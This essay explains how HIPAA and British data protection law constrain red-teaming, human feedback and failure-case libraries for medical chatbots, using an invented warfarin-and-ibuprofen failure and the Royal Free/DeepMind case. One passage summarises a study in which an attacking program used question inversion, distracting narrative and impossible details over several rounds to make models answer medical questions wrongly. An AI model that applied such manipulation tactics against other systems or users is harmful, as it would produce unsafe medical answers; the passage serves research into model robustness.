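# Privacy law as a constraint on red-teaming and human feedback in medical AI

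## What developers need from patient data, and what privacy law protects

Medical AI ranges from chatbots that answer patients' questions to programs that draft doctors' notes. All of it makes mistakes, and developers find many of them by reading records of what happened when real people used the software. Because these records concern patients, privacy law limits who may read them, how long anyone may keep them and whether a developer may reuse them for a purpose the patient never had in mind. Much safety work therefore uses substitutes for real patient records or is done inside the hospital that holds them.

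In an invented example, a hospital in Ohio offers its patients a chatbot licensed from a software vendor, which rents the underlying language model from an AI company. One night a 71-year-old man with a mechanical heart valve writes that he takes warfarin, that he fell on the church steps and his knee has swollen, and that he has ibuprofen in the cupboard. He asks whether he can take it. The chatbot replies that ibuprofen is fine if he takes it with food and keeps to the dose on the packet. This advice is dangerous because warfarin slows clotting, while ibuprofen impairs platelets and can make the stomach bleed, so taking them together raises the risk of serious bleeding.

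A developer could use that exchange in several ways. If a hospital pharmacist marks the answer as wrong and writes a better one, that is *human feedback*, meaning people's ratings, comparisons or corrections of a model's answers, which developers use to train or evaluate the model. If the vendor stores the exchange so that engineers can rerun it after each update, it becomes a *failure case*, a record of a model's error that includes enough of the input to reproduce and study it. A tester could also start from the exchange when *red-teaming*, which means deliberately trying to make a model give harmful, false or private output to find its weaknesses. The tester might swap in brand names, mention the warfarin ten messages before the ibuprofen, or have the patient insist that a doctor has already agreed.

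These uses require different amounts of the original data. A red-team tester can take just the pattern (a blood thinner, a painkiller and a reassuring answer) and invent a new patient around it. An engineer looking for the cause of the failure may need every word the model received, including any medication list the software pulled from the man's chart, because an odd abbreviation in that list may have caused the error.

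### How a comparison trains a model

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one a mark, so developers often collect feedback as comparisons. The pharmacist sees the man's message with two answers beneath it. Answer A tells him to leave the ibuprofen alone and ring the clinic that manages his warfarin. Answer B is the reassuring one. The pharmacist picks A. From many thousands of such choices the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score r. The fitting rests on one assumption about how scores relate to choices:

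P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. Suppose the reward model starts out scoring the reassuring answer at 1 and the warning at 0. The formula then gives the warning a probability of σ(−1), about 0.27. But the pharmacist did choose the warning, so training pushes r(A) up and r(B) down. More exactly, it minimises the sum of −ln σ(r(A) − r(B)) over all the comparisons, with A standing for whichever answer the person preferred. For this pair the penalty begins at 1.31. Once the warning leads by two points its probability is 0.88 and the penalty has fallen to 0.13. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. (Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the pairs directly. They need the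 same text.)

The score belongs to an answer given a prompt, and r(A) is shorthand for r(prompt, A). The prompt matters here because "Ibuprofen is fine with food" would be reasonable advice for a healthy 25-year-old with a sprained ankle. A reward model trained on the pharmacist's choice without the man's message could learn to score ibuprofen advice lower for everybody, or learn nothing useful.

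If the hospital is wary of sharing text and instead sends the vendor a monthly figure, such as 41 complaints about advice on painkillers, the vendor learns which topic to investigate. But the figure contains no prompt and no pair of answers, so the vendor has nothing to put into the formula. The formula doesn't require the man's name or the church steps, but it does require the warfarin, and a pharmacist would probably also want the age and the heart valve before choosing between two answers.

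### Where red-team questions come from

Red-teaming can start without patient data. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, took their first seed questions from MedQA, a public set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each of 16 models, they sampled 100 questions that the model had answered correctly. An attacking program then had up to five rounds of conversation to make the model answer each question incorrectly, using six permitted tools. For instance, it could invert the question, add distracting narrative or insert a physiologically impossible detail. After every reply, the program chose its next move based on the whole dialogue.

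These attacks turned about 94% of the correct answers wrong. Even the most robust model, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69% of its questions. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. A program that keeps attacking until the model fails or the budget runs out can show that a failure exists and can be reached, but not how often patients reach it or whether they encounter failures that nobody thought to test. To answer those questions, developers want many ordinary conversations.

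### How many conversations are enough

A chatbot can pass a test without failures and still have a failure rate above zero. Suppose it gives dangerous advice at a true rate p, and reviewers check n independent conversations and find nothing wrong. The chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, reviewers would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

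Statisticians call this the rule of three. The statistician Hanley described it in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* later urged surgeons to use it, since they can be tempted to call an operation safe because nothing has gone wrong so far.

If reviewers find no failures in 500 conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6%, or about 1 in 170. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 conversations without a failure, or roughly 47,000 if one failure turns up. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a chatbot that handles 200,000 conversations a month would give about twenty dangerous answers in that month, and a test of 500 conversations would miss the problem 95 times out of 100.

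Those conversations also have to be independent and drawn from the kind of use the developer wants to know about. Thirty thousand rewordings of the warfarin question are much closer to one case than to 30,000. Rare situations require searching through even more conversations. If one conversation in a thousand involves a patient on warfarin asking about painkillers, then bounding the failure rate *among those patients* at 1 in 100 takes 300 such conversations, and finding them means searching about 300,000. At two minutes each, reading 30,000 conversations takes a clinician a thousand hours. Another AI model could read them, but unless the hospital runs that model on its own machines, one more company receives the patients' words.

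### The legal vocabulary

The man with the swollen knee might not mind a pharmacist reading his message but might object to an engineer doing so at a company he has never heard of. He could have good reason to object, since the message discloses a serious heart condition. Training adds another risk, because models can memorise parts of their training data and repeat them. In *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical hospital whose note-writing model was trained on discharge summaries that still had names in them. A doctor writing up one patient accepts a suggested line that contains another patient's name and phone number. The paper concedes that researchers have poorly measured how common or severe such leaks are.

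In the United States, the main law on health records is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), and its Privacy Rule governs what holders of those records may do with them. *§ 160.103 Definitions*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), defines *protected health information*, or PHI, as information that a health care provider, health plan, employer or clearinghouse creates or receives; that relates to a person's past, present or future health, care or payment for care; and that identifies the person or gives a reasonable basis to believe it could be used to identify them. The definition covers information in any form, including chat logs as well as charts. It excludes, among other things, employment records that a covered entity holds as an employer and records of people who have been dead for more than 50 years.

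A *covered entity* is a health plan, a clearinghouse (a firm that converts billing and similar data into standard formats) or a provider that sends health information electronically in connection with certain standard transactions, such as insurance claims. The Ohio hospital is a covered entity. A *business associate* is an outside person or firm that creates, receives, maintains or transmits PHI on a covered entity's behalf for functions that include data analysis, quality assurance and patient safety work. The chatbot vendor is a business associate, and so is the AI company behind it if that company handles the patients' messages, because the definition includes subcontractors. "Disclosure" includes giving access to anyone outside the entity that holds the information. If the hospital lets one of the vendor's engineers read the warfarin exchange on a hospital screen, it has disclosed the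 exchange, even if no file is transferred.

The hospital and the vendor must have a written contract, called a *business associate agreement* (BAA). According to HHS, the federal health department that enforces HIPAA, the contract must specify what the business associate will do and require it to protect the information. The business associate is also directly liable under parts of the HIPAA rules. The law firm Holland & Hart points out that a BAA lets a vendor handle PHI for the provider but doesn't widen the uses that HIPAA allows. If the hospital would need the patient's authorisation to make a disclosure itself, it needs the same authorisation before it shares the information with the vendor.

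Two further terms describe data that someone has altered to hide the patient. *De-identified* data is health data that HIPAA no longer treats as identifying anyone, either because the holder has removed a list of identifiers or because an expert has judged the remaining risk of identification very small. *Pseudonymised* data has codes in place of names, but someone with extra information can still identify the person. If the hospital relabels the man "patient 4417" and keeps the list that links numbers to names, it has pseudonymised the exchange. European law generally still treats such data as personal, as Tonekaboni and colleagues explain, and exempts only anonymous data, meaning data that nobody can reasonably link to an individual. A file that is de-identified under HIPAA may therefore still be personal data under European law.

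### Who has to obey which law

Whether HIPAA applies depends on who holds the data. It binds covered entities and their business associates, and HHS states that anyone else does not have to comply. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, is based instead on whether the information relates to an identifiable person. Where it applies, hospitals, start-ups and advertising firms all have duties under it, and the conditions are stricter for health data. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, a US financial privacy law, is closer to HIPAA in design. It applies to financial institutions and the non-public information they hold about their customers, and it limits what outside firms may do with information they receive from those institutions. A bank's record that a customer paid a cardiology bill would normally fall under that act, while the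 cardiologist's copy of the same bill falls under HIPAA.

The American approach leaves a large gap for consumer products. If the man had typed his question into a consumer chatbot at home, HIPAA would probably not have applied. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for connecting medical records to its chatbot, is outside the statute because OpenAI does not offer it as a covered entity or a business associate, according to JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI*. In Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026), the law professor Glenn Cohen warns that patients who share their records with AI can expose themselves to new risks. Subject to other laws and its own promises, a developer of a consumer product may therefore have more freedom to use real conversations than a hospital's vendor has, even though the medical content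 is the same.

More records may soon cross that line. HHS has issued a new version of the Privacy Rule that gives patients their records within 15 days and makes transfers to personal health apps free, according to Pennic (2026) in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*. GAO, Congress's audit office, lists the effective date as January 19, 2027, in its review *Department of Health and Human Services*.

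The Health Information Privacy Reform Act would narrow the gap by setting HIPAA-like rules for data from wearable devices and health apps. A Senate committee sent the bill to the full chamber in August 2026, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee*. According to *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, an analysis by Sahha, a company that sells health-data software, the committee's text would also have HHS write regulations on how HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard applies to information that developers use to train or validate an AI model. That standard limits a disclosure to what its purpose requires. The committee cut the one provision that would have made health apps tell their users that HIPAA does not protect their data.

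## HIPAA: who may see a failed AI answer about a patient

Under the Privacy Rule, a hospital or its contractor may use or disclose PHI only if the rule permits or requires it. Most permissions depend on who receives the information and for what purpose, so one engineer may lawfully read the warfarin exchange while a colleague on another project may not. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*, Congress had told HHS to issue privacy standards if Congress did not pass a privacy law in time. HHS published the standards in December 2000, and lawyers now have to fit AI testing into categories meant for audits, clinical trials and drug recalls.

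Suppose the hospital's log holds the man's question, the chatbot's reply, his name, his record number and the time, 11.40 pm on Sunday 8 March 2026. His message names the town where he fell. The log also holds two items that the software pulled from his chart: the model and serial number of his heart valve, and a medication list with the line "warfarin: hold 27 Feb for colonoscopy, resume 4 Mar". An engineer would want to examine that line closely, because a model that missed the second date could have treated him as someone who had stopped taking warfarin, whatever he had typed.

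### The hospital's own staff

On Monday morning a nurse reads the log and phones the man to ask about bleeding, which is treatment and hardly restricted by the rule. The log then goes to the hospital's quality team. Under 45 CFR 164.506, a hospital may use PHI for its own *health care operations* without asking the patient, and 164.501 defines these to include quality assessment and improvement, patient safety activities and auditing. The pharmacist can therefore mark the answer wrong, write a better one and store both. The team can also search the past year's logs for similar answers and use them to write prompts for red-teaming the hospital's chatbot.

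The main limit on the team is the minimum necessary standard (164.502(b)). The hospital must decide in advance which staff need which kinds of information, and it may not use a whole medical record without a specific justification. A pharmacist comparing two answers doesn't need most of the chart, but an engineer reproducing the error may need more of it. If the software fed the model 40 pages, the engineer may need all 40, and someone should write down why. The standard therefore seldom stops a hospital from reproducing a failure, but it does rule out giving every engineer a login to the full records in case one of them needs it.

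*Psychotherapy notes* are one of two kinds of record with tighter rules. They are a mental health professional's notes on what a patient said in counselling, kept apart from the main chart. Hospitals generally need the patient's authorisation to use them even for quality work, with narrow exceptions such as training student therapists. The definition doesn't cover the warfarin exchange, or a patient's conversation with a chatbot about depression, because no professional recorded that conversation. But if a therapist uses AI to draft session notes and files them separately, the quality team may need each patient's authorisation to check those drafts for errors.

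Records from federally assisted addiction programmes come under a separate regulation, 42 CFR Part 2. A February 2024 rule brought it closer to HIPAA, with compliance due by 16 February 2026, according to The HIPAA Journal. A patient can now sign one consent covering all future uses of these records for treatment, payment and health care operations. For most other records, HIPAA requires no consent for those purposes. If the man's medication list included methadone from an addiction clinic, the hospital might have to remove that line before sending the list to anyone, and that line could have caused the model's error.

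### The vendor, for one hospital and for several

The hospital may send the exchange to the vendor under their BAA, because repairing the hospital's chatbot is work on the hospital's behalf. A BAA generally cannot widen the uses HIPAA allows, but 45 CFR 164.504(e) makes two exceptions, for the vendor's own management and administration and for *data aggregation*. When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy the PHI if feasible. So a vendor that reruns a library of failure cases after every update can keep the warfarin exchange in the library while the Ohio hospital remains a customer. Afterwards it would normally have to delete the exchange, but it could keep a de-identified copy if the contract had allowed it to make one.

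Data aggregation is narrowly defined. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, it means that a business associate combines PHI it holds for one covered entity with PHI it holds for another, to permit analyses that relate to the health care operations of those entities. The permission could still help a good deal with rare failures. If one conversation in a thousand involves warfarin and painkillers, a hospital with 20,000 conversations a month would need 15 months to collect 300 relevant ones, which can be enough to bound the failure rate at 1 in 100. Fifteen such hospitals using the same vendor could collect that many in a month, if each BAA authorises aggregation.

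Hospitals have less room to warn each other directly. Section 164.506(c)(4) permits a hospital to disclose patient information for another hospital's quality work only when both have or had a relationship with the patient. The Ohio hospital therefore can't send the man's log to a Texas hospital he has never visited, but it can describe the pattern using an invented patient.

### Operations, research or neither

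A fix made for the Ohio hospital may reach every customer, since they all run the same software. This causes little difficulty if the exchange stays where it is and the vendor distributes only the corrected software. But lawyers disagree about which permission, if any, would let the vendor add the exchange, along with thousands of others, to the training data for a new model that it will sell everywhere.

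One view treats the vendor's work on the chatbot as part of the hospital's operations, because the hospital needs a safe chatbot, the vendor builds it on the hospital's behalf, and the benefit to other customers is a side effect. Morgan Lewis accepts that the operations permission may support some AI analytics, particularly where the work serves the covered entity's own operations, but warns that calling a project quality improvement does not make every use of PHI in it lawful. The definition in 164.501 supports that warning because it covers activities "of the covered entity", and selling a better chatbot to other customers is the vendor's own business. A vendor might instead rely on the clause about its own management and administration. The rule doesn't define that phrase, but if it included product development, the exception would remove much of the restriction on contractors using PHI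 for their own purposes.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argued in June 2023 that AI development can be research under HIPAA, which defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A developer can meet the first part of the definition by setting out a goal, a process and a way to evaluate the result. On the second part, the firm cites guidance from the federal office that oversees research on human subjects, under which publication does not determine whether an activity was designed to produce such knowledge. HHS also treats a drug company's commercial trials as research, although the aim is to sell a drug. By the same logic, the firm says, systematic AI development arguably qualifies if the developer intends to apply the AI more broadly.

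Arguing that a study counts as operations tends to weaken the case that it is research, and vice versa. Quality studies count as operations only if generalizable knowledge is not their primary purpose, whereas research must aim at it. If a vendor tells the hospital that a study is only about the hospital's chatbot, but tells a review board that it will produce knowledge about chatbots in general, each statement could be used to challenge the other.

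The comparison with drug trials works well for a planned study of how often a chatbot endangers patients on warfarin, because the result would be relevant to other hospitals whether or not anyone published it. The comparison is weaker for a training run on last month's conversations, which produces software that works elsewhere but is hard to describe as knowledge. Such training may well be neither research nor part of the hospital's operations, in which case the vendor needs each patient's authorisation or de-identified data.

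### Permission from the patient or a review board

Even if the vendor's work counts as research, HIPAA generally still requires patients' authorisation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. An *authorisation* is a signed form that describes the information, names who will disclose it and who will receive it, states the purpose, and gives an expiry date or event. The patient can revoke it later, but that doesn't undo what the hospital has already done in reliance on it. The hospital generally cannot make treatment depend on a signature.

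If the man signs an authorization, the vendor can have the whole exchange, and the minimum necessary standard no longer applies. This may be the simplest course for one striking failure, since somebody can ring him and ask. It works badly for measuring rare failures. If one patient in five signs, collecting 30,000 conversations means asking the patients behind 150,000. Those who agree may also differ from those who refuse, perhaps in age, illness or trust in the hospital, and a failure that mostly affects those who refuse would look rarer than it is.

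Researchers can use PHI for a study without patients' signed authorisation if an institutional review board, which vets research on people, or a privacy board grants a *waiver* under 164.512(i). The use must pose no more than minimal risk to patients' privacy, and the researchers must show that they could not practicably do the study without the waiver or without the PHI. To show minimal risk, they need a plan to protect identifiers, a plan to destroy them at the earliest opportunity unless there is a good reason to keep them, and written assurances that the PHI will not be reused or disclosed elsewhere, with limited exceptions. A privacy board must include someone with no ties to the hospital or the study's sponsor.

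A study of 30,000 past conversations could plausibly meet these conditions. A permanent library of failure cases is less likely to meet them because it is meant for reuse. The researchers could run the study under a waiver and keep de-identified versions of the failures afterwards. The vendor also needs a BAA that permits it to use PHI for research. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that such a clause is not typical and is often negotiated.

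### Outside testers and altered copies

Whether an outside red team may read the exchange depends largely on who hired it. If the hospital hires a security firm to attack its chatbot, the firm can sign a BAA and work from real logs, since testing its own system is part of the hospital's operations. University researchers or volunteers at a public event, pursuing their own questions, need the man's authorisation, a waiver or an altered copy. A public benchmark, which anyone may download, in practice needs de-identified data or invented cases.

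Under 164.514(e), a hospital may share a *limited data set* with researchers who sign a data use agreement. The hospital removes names, street addresses, phone numbers, record numbers, device serial numbers and other direct identifiers, but may leave in dates, ages, towns and postcodes. The agreement limits who may use the data and for what, and the recipient promises not to identify or contact anyone. The data remains PHI, and the hospital may share it only for research, public health or health care operations, but it needs neither authorisation nor a waiver to do so. This suits the warfarin exchange, because the hospital can remove the man's name and keep the medication dates. A limited data set cannot be used in an unrestricted public benchmark, because anonymous downloaders would not have signed the agreement.

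These conditions don't apply to de-identified data, though other laws and contracts may. The tests for the two methods are in 164.514(b). *Safe Harbor* requires the hospital to remove 18 categories of identifier for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The hospital must remove all places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. It must also remove every part of a date about the patient except the year. Ages up to 89 may stay, and anyone older becomes "90 or over". Finally, the hospital must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the person. If the local paper had reported that a retired mayor with a heart valve fell outside church that Sunday, and the privacy officer had read it, removing the 18 categories would not be enough.

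Safe Harbor is hard to apply to chat messages because people scatter identifiers through ordinary sentences. If each conversation contains three identifiers and a program catches 99% of them, it would miss about 900 in 30,000 conversations. Safe Harbor makes no allowance for a 1% miss rate.

For *Expert Determination*, someone with suitable statistical knowledge must assess whether an anticipated recipient could identify a person from the data, alone or with other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results. The risk must be "very small", but the rule sets no numerical threshold. As part of the analysis, the expert estimates how many people fit the description. Suppose 300 men aged 71 live in the man's county and one in 300 has a mechanical valve. Then the description fits one person, probably him. If Ohio has 60,000 men of that age, the same description fits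 about 200 statewide. The expert might therefore delete the county and keep the age and the valve. Approval is harder if the data will be published, because anyone could then be a recipient.

An expert may also approve shifting all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which preserves the intervals between them. The team behind MIMIC, a widely used collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, does this. Pseudonymising data does not by itself de-identify it, though Morgan Lewis finds that people commonly think it does. The firm also cautions against assuming that synthetic data is automatically de-identified.

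| Version of the exchange | What comes out | Can an engineer reproduce the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Full log, for the quality team or the vendor under a BAA | Only what the purpose does not require | Yes, if the log holds everything the model received |
| Limited data set | Name, record number, valve serial number | Very probably, because the medication dates remain |
| Safe Harbor | Those items, the town, and the day and month of every date | Doubtful if the dates caused the error |
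| Expert Determination | Whatever the expert considers too identifying; dates may shift | Often, if the intervals and the drug list survive |
| Invented case | The man himself | It tests the same pattern but may miss the original cause |

In the Safe Harbor version, the suspicious line becomes "warfarin: hold [date] for colonoscopy, resume [date]". A model cannot determine from this line whether the man has restarted warfarin. It may give the right answer by defaulting to a cautious response, or the wrong one for a new reason. An engineer might write "resumed four days ago" to keep the meaning without a calendar date, but this also changes the model's input.

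Before it releases anything, the hospital can measure how much the Safe Harbor edits change the failure rate. Chatbots often answer the same prompt differently, so the team runs each version many times. Suppose the full log produces the dangerous answer in 8 runs out of 20 and the Safe Harbor copy in none. If the copy still failed 40% of the time, the chance of 20 safe answers in a row would be 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000, so the edits almost certainly removed something that contributed to the failure. The team can then restore the details one at a time, in a form that passes the legal test, until the failure comes back.

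### Dinerstein v. Google

The best-known American lawsuit over hospital records and AI centred on the dates in those records. The University of Chicago's medical centre gave Google records of adult patients' visits between 2010 and mid-2016, for research on predicting outcomes such as death in hospital and readmission. Staff had removed names and other direct identifiers, but the file still included dates of service and free-text notes. Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed at the hospital twice in 2015, sued the university and Google in 2019, arguing that Google could identify the patients by matching the dates against the location data it collects from phones.

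HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so Dinerstein relied on state law, including breach of contract and invasion of privacy. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2020. In 2023 the appeals court in Chicago upheld the dismissal because Dinerstein lacked standing. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury. Dinerstein had not alleged that Google had identified him or tried to, and Google's contract with the university prohibited it from trying.

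That ruling doesn't settle whether the transfer complied with HIPAA. A file with full service dates fails Safe Harbor, but it can qualify as a limited data set if the other identifiers are gone and the recipient has signed a data use agreement. For a hospital sharing the warfarin log with its dates intact, the case offers some reassurance, mainly about lawsuits in federal court, but HHS can open an investigation without an injured plaintiff.

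### Reports to safety bodies and manufacturers

A 2005 statute lets American hospitals send confidential reports of medical errors to a *patient safety organisation*, a body on a federal list that collects reports from many providers and advises them on preventing harm. HIPAA treats the organisation as a business associate and its safety work as part of the hospital's operations, so the hospital can include the man's details without his authorisation. The organisation can also see that chatbots from three different vendors all mishandle warfarin, which a vendor would miss if it pooled failures only from its own customers.

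The organisation is limited in what it can tell the vendors. The statute restricts disclosure of the reports and analyses. It also makes them privileged, which generally keeps them out of lawsuits and encourages hospitals to be frank. The organisation can pass a report to a vendor only under one of the statute's exceptions, for instance by removing the identities of both the patients and the hospitals. Writing a report about a chat log does not make the original log privileged, so the hospital can still send the log to its own vendor under the BAA.

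A hospital can share PHI more freely with a vendor whose chatbot counts as a medical device. Under 164.512(b)(1)(iii), it may disclose PHI to the person responsible for a product regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for activities related to the product's quality, safety or effectiveness. These activities include collecting reports of adverse events and defects, enabling recalls and repairs, and monitoring a product after launch. The hospital doesn't need an authorisation or a BAA, but the minimum necessary standard still applies. The manufacturer could receive the warfarin exchange, including its dates, as a defect report and use it to repair the product for every customer. It is less clear whether the manufacturer could also keep the text as training data.

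Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation in 2016, but the exemption covers tools that health professionals use, so a chatbot advising patients about their own drugs is unlikely to qualify. A vendor that markets its chatbot as a source of general information, in the hope of avoiding FDA regulation, also weakens its claim to receive failure reports this way. The supplier of the underlying language model usually can't use this route because another company is responsible for the finished device.

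### Law, contracts and caution

HIPAA does block some safety work, as developers complain. It prevents a hospital from posting real conversations on the internet or showing them to volunteers, and it probably prevents a vendor from training a general product on identifiable conversations without the patients' agreement. These are serious losses, because outsiders find failures that a hospital's own staff would not think to look for. Without the patient's signature, though, the hospital can still study every failed answer in full, hire a red team, have the vendor reproduce the error, compare failure rates with other hospitals and give researchers a version that keeps the dates.

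Contracts often permit less than the Privacy Rule allows. If a BAA has no clause on aggregation, de-identification or research, the vendor cannot do any of them, even where HIPAA would let the hospital grant permission. Morgan Lewis' *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026) advises organisations to confirm that their BAAs explicitly permit access by every company in the AI system, including subcontractors and hosting providers, and to avoid or limit training on PHI unless the model runs in a closed environment developed by or for the covered entity. The advice on training is the firm's view of prudent practice, as the Privacy Rule contains no such ban. The AI company may also set its own terms, as OpenAI does in its BAA.

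Hospitals are also cautious because most of HIPAA's permissions allow disclosure without requiring it. HHS can penalise a hospital for an improper disclosure, but not for declining to make a permitted one. A compliance officer who refuses a request for the warfarin log therefore runs little legal risk under HIPAA, even if the same failure then injures someone in Texas.

The rule is also partly to blame, along with the contracts. Lawyers draft narrowly partly because the boundary between operations and research is unsettled, and the limits in 164.504(e) carry over into every BAA. Law-firm advice is also poor evidence of how many safety projects have stalled, or why. For failures inside one hospital, the most likely obstacle is a missing clause that the hospital and the vendor could add, but the rule itself is the obstacle to sharing failures in full publicly.

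### The November 2026 amendments

HHS published its amendments to the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026. According to GAO's report B-338944, HHS's stated aim was to change standards that may discourage patients' access to records or the coordination of their care, and so hold back "value-based" care, which pays providers for keeping people well.

A new paragraph, 164.506(c)(6), lets covered entities disclose PHI without authorisation to social services agencies, community organisations and home-care providers when they coordinate care for a particular person, according to Gayed's investment newsletter *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (2026). Pharmacies will no longer have to collect a signature showing that they offered patients a privacy notice, according to *The end of “sign here for HIPAA” is on the horizon* (2026), a notice from NCPA, the community pharmacists' trade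 association. Covered entities have 180 days after the January effective date to comply, and Pennic reports a longer transition for amending some BAAs.

None of the changes in these accounts concerns testing or training AI. The new paragraph would let the Ohio hospital talk to a housing agency about the man's front steps, but it would not cover a red team studying his chatbot conversation, because the team is not coordinating his care. HHS's (2021) proposal had the same focus. It would have clarified that operations include care coordination and case management, and relaxed the minimum necessary standard for that work on individual patients. The longer transition could still help indirectly, since a hospital that has to reopen its BAAs anyway can add the missing clauses on aggregation and research.

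Faster access to records could also help. HIPAA doesn't restrict what patients do with their own copies, so the man could request his records under the new 15-day deadline and give them to any red team. He could demand the chat log only if it is part of his medical record or the hospital uses it to make decisions about patients.

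## The Royal Free hospital and DeepMind: safety testing on 1.6 million records

An American hospital can usually test new software on its own patients' records without asking them, because HIPAA treats such testing as part of running the hospital. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), began testing a kidney app with the records of about 1.6 million patients. Its partner was DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought the year before. In 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, ruled that the trust had broken that law.

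### An app with fixed rules

The app, Streams, warned clinicians about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can be fatal. One early sign is a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. A worrying result can sit in a hospital computer until somebody opens it. Streams checked new results as they arrived and, if it found a problem, sent an alert to a clinician's phone with the patient's earlier results and diagnoses.

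DeepMind had made its name in machine learning, but Streams used none. It applied a formula that NHS England, the body that runs the health service there, introduced for all hospitals in 2014. The formula divides the new creatinine result by a baseline, which is the lowest result from the past week or, if there is none, the median of results from the rest of the past year. A ratio of 1.5 or more triggers an alert. A woman whose usual level is 80 micromoles per litre and whose new result is 136 has a ratio of 1.7, so Streams would alert her doctor. (Other rules cover smaller, faster rises and patients with no earlier results.)

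Even fixed rules need testing, because an app can apply them to the wrong data. If the import dropped the blood tests the woman's family doctor had ordered, Streams might have no baseline for her. In *Request for information* (2016), a letter to the government's adviser on patient data, the Royal Free Hospital's medical director, Stephen Powis, described three rounds of tests between December 2015 and May 2016, lasting 13 days in all. Staff checked the wireless connection, tried out the design and compared the patient details in the app with those in the hospital's existing systems.

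### Implied consent and the ruling

The trust signed its agreement with Google's British company on 30 September 2015, and DeepMind began processing the records on 18 November, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The records identified people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. A campaign group complained to the ICO in June 2016, according to medConfidential's *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017). Clinicians were already using Streams when the ICO ruled in July 2017.

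Besides data protection law, English hospitals must obey the *duty of confidence*, a judge-made rule that generally stops a doctor from passing on what a patient has disclosed unless the patient consents. When information is shared for the patient's own care, the health service treats that consent as implied. If a GP refers a woman to a surgeon, the surgeon can read the referral letter without her signing a form, because she would expect the surgeon to read it. The trust relied on implied consent, arguing that it was building Streams for clinicians to use in treating these same patients.

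Fiona Caldicott, who advised the government as National Data Guardian, pointed out a problem with that argument in *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016). The trust had also told her that Streams was a prototype not yet in use. If no clinician was relying on the app, she reasoned, the trust was not sharing the records for anyone's care. In a February 2017 letter quoted in ITPro's *Data guardian criticises DeepMind data sharing with NHS*, she added that patients would not reasonably have expected the trust to share their records for this purpose.

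The ICO agreed. It noted that someone who had visited the emergency department once in five years would not expect an outside company to have their record for testing a phone app. The law firm HSF Kramer counts breaches of at least four of the eight principles in the Data Protection Act 1998, the law then in force:

| Principle | What the ICO found |
|---|---|
| Fair and lawful processing | The trust had no valid legal basis for the testing and had not adequately informed patients |
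| Adequate, relevant and not excessive data | The trust had not shown that it needed 1.6 million records |
| Respect for people's rights | Patients who did not know about the testing could not object to it |
| Security, including contracts with outside processors | The agreement did too little to limit the data and its use |

The trust had to sign an undertaking, a formal promise to the regulator. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) lists its four requirements: establish a legal basis for the project and any future trials, set out how the trust would respect confidentiality in those trials, complete a privacy impact assessment, and commission an outside audit. The ICO had the power to issue fines of up to £500,000 but did not fine the trust. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, it is doubtful that the law would have allowed a fine, because the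 breach had to be likely to cause substantial damage or distress. The trust continued to use Streams.

### The trust's defence

Powis argued that testing on live data was normal practice and a safety requirement for any hospital system that clinicians would rely on. His argument is serious because testing only on invented patients cannot show whether an app copes with the Royal Free's records, which include duplicate entries and tests ordered elsewhere. Releasing Streams without testing this could have harmed people.

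He also defended the amount of data. The formula needs one year of creatinine results, but a doctor treating kidney injury may want to know about a transplant or four similar episodes over three years. If Streams lacked that history, a clinician relying on it could make an avoidable mistake. This argument concerns what Streams would need once it was in service, and does not show that a 13-day test needed the history of everyone who had visited in five years.

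The ICO accepted the trust's account that DeepMind was a *processor*. Under British law, a processor acts on the instructions of a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, much as a business associate acts for an American hospital. Powis (2016) wrote in December that the trust had used patient data only to test the app, never to develop it, although his July letter had said the tests focused on "refining the design and functionality". In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, DeepMind's Suleyman and King (2017) said the company had underestimated the rules on patient data and had failed to involve patients and the public.

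A&O Shearman calls DeepMind's involvement largely a "red herring", because the trust would have committed most of the same breaches if it had built and tested Streams alone. That makes the ruling more restrictive for hospitals than the press coverage, which concentrated on Google, suggested. A better contract would have fixed only one of the four breaches, and the trust would still have had no legal basis for its test.

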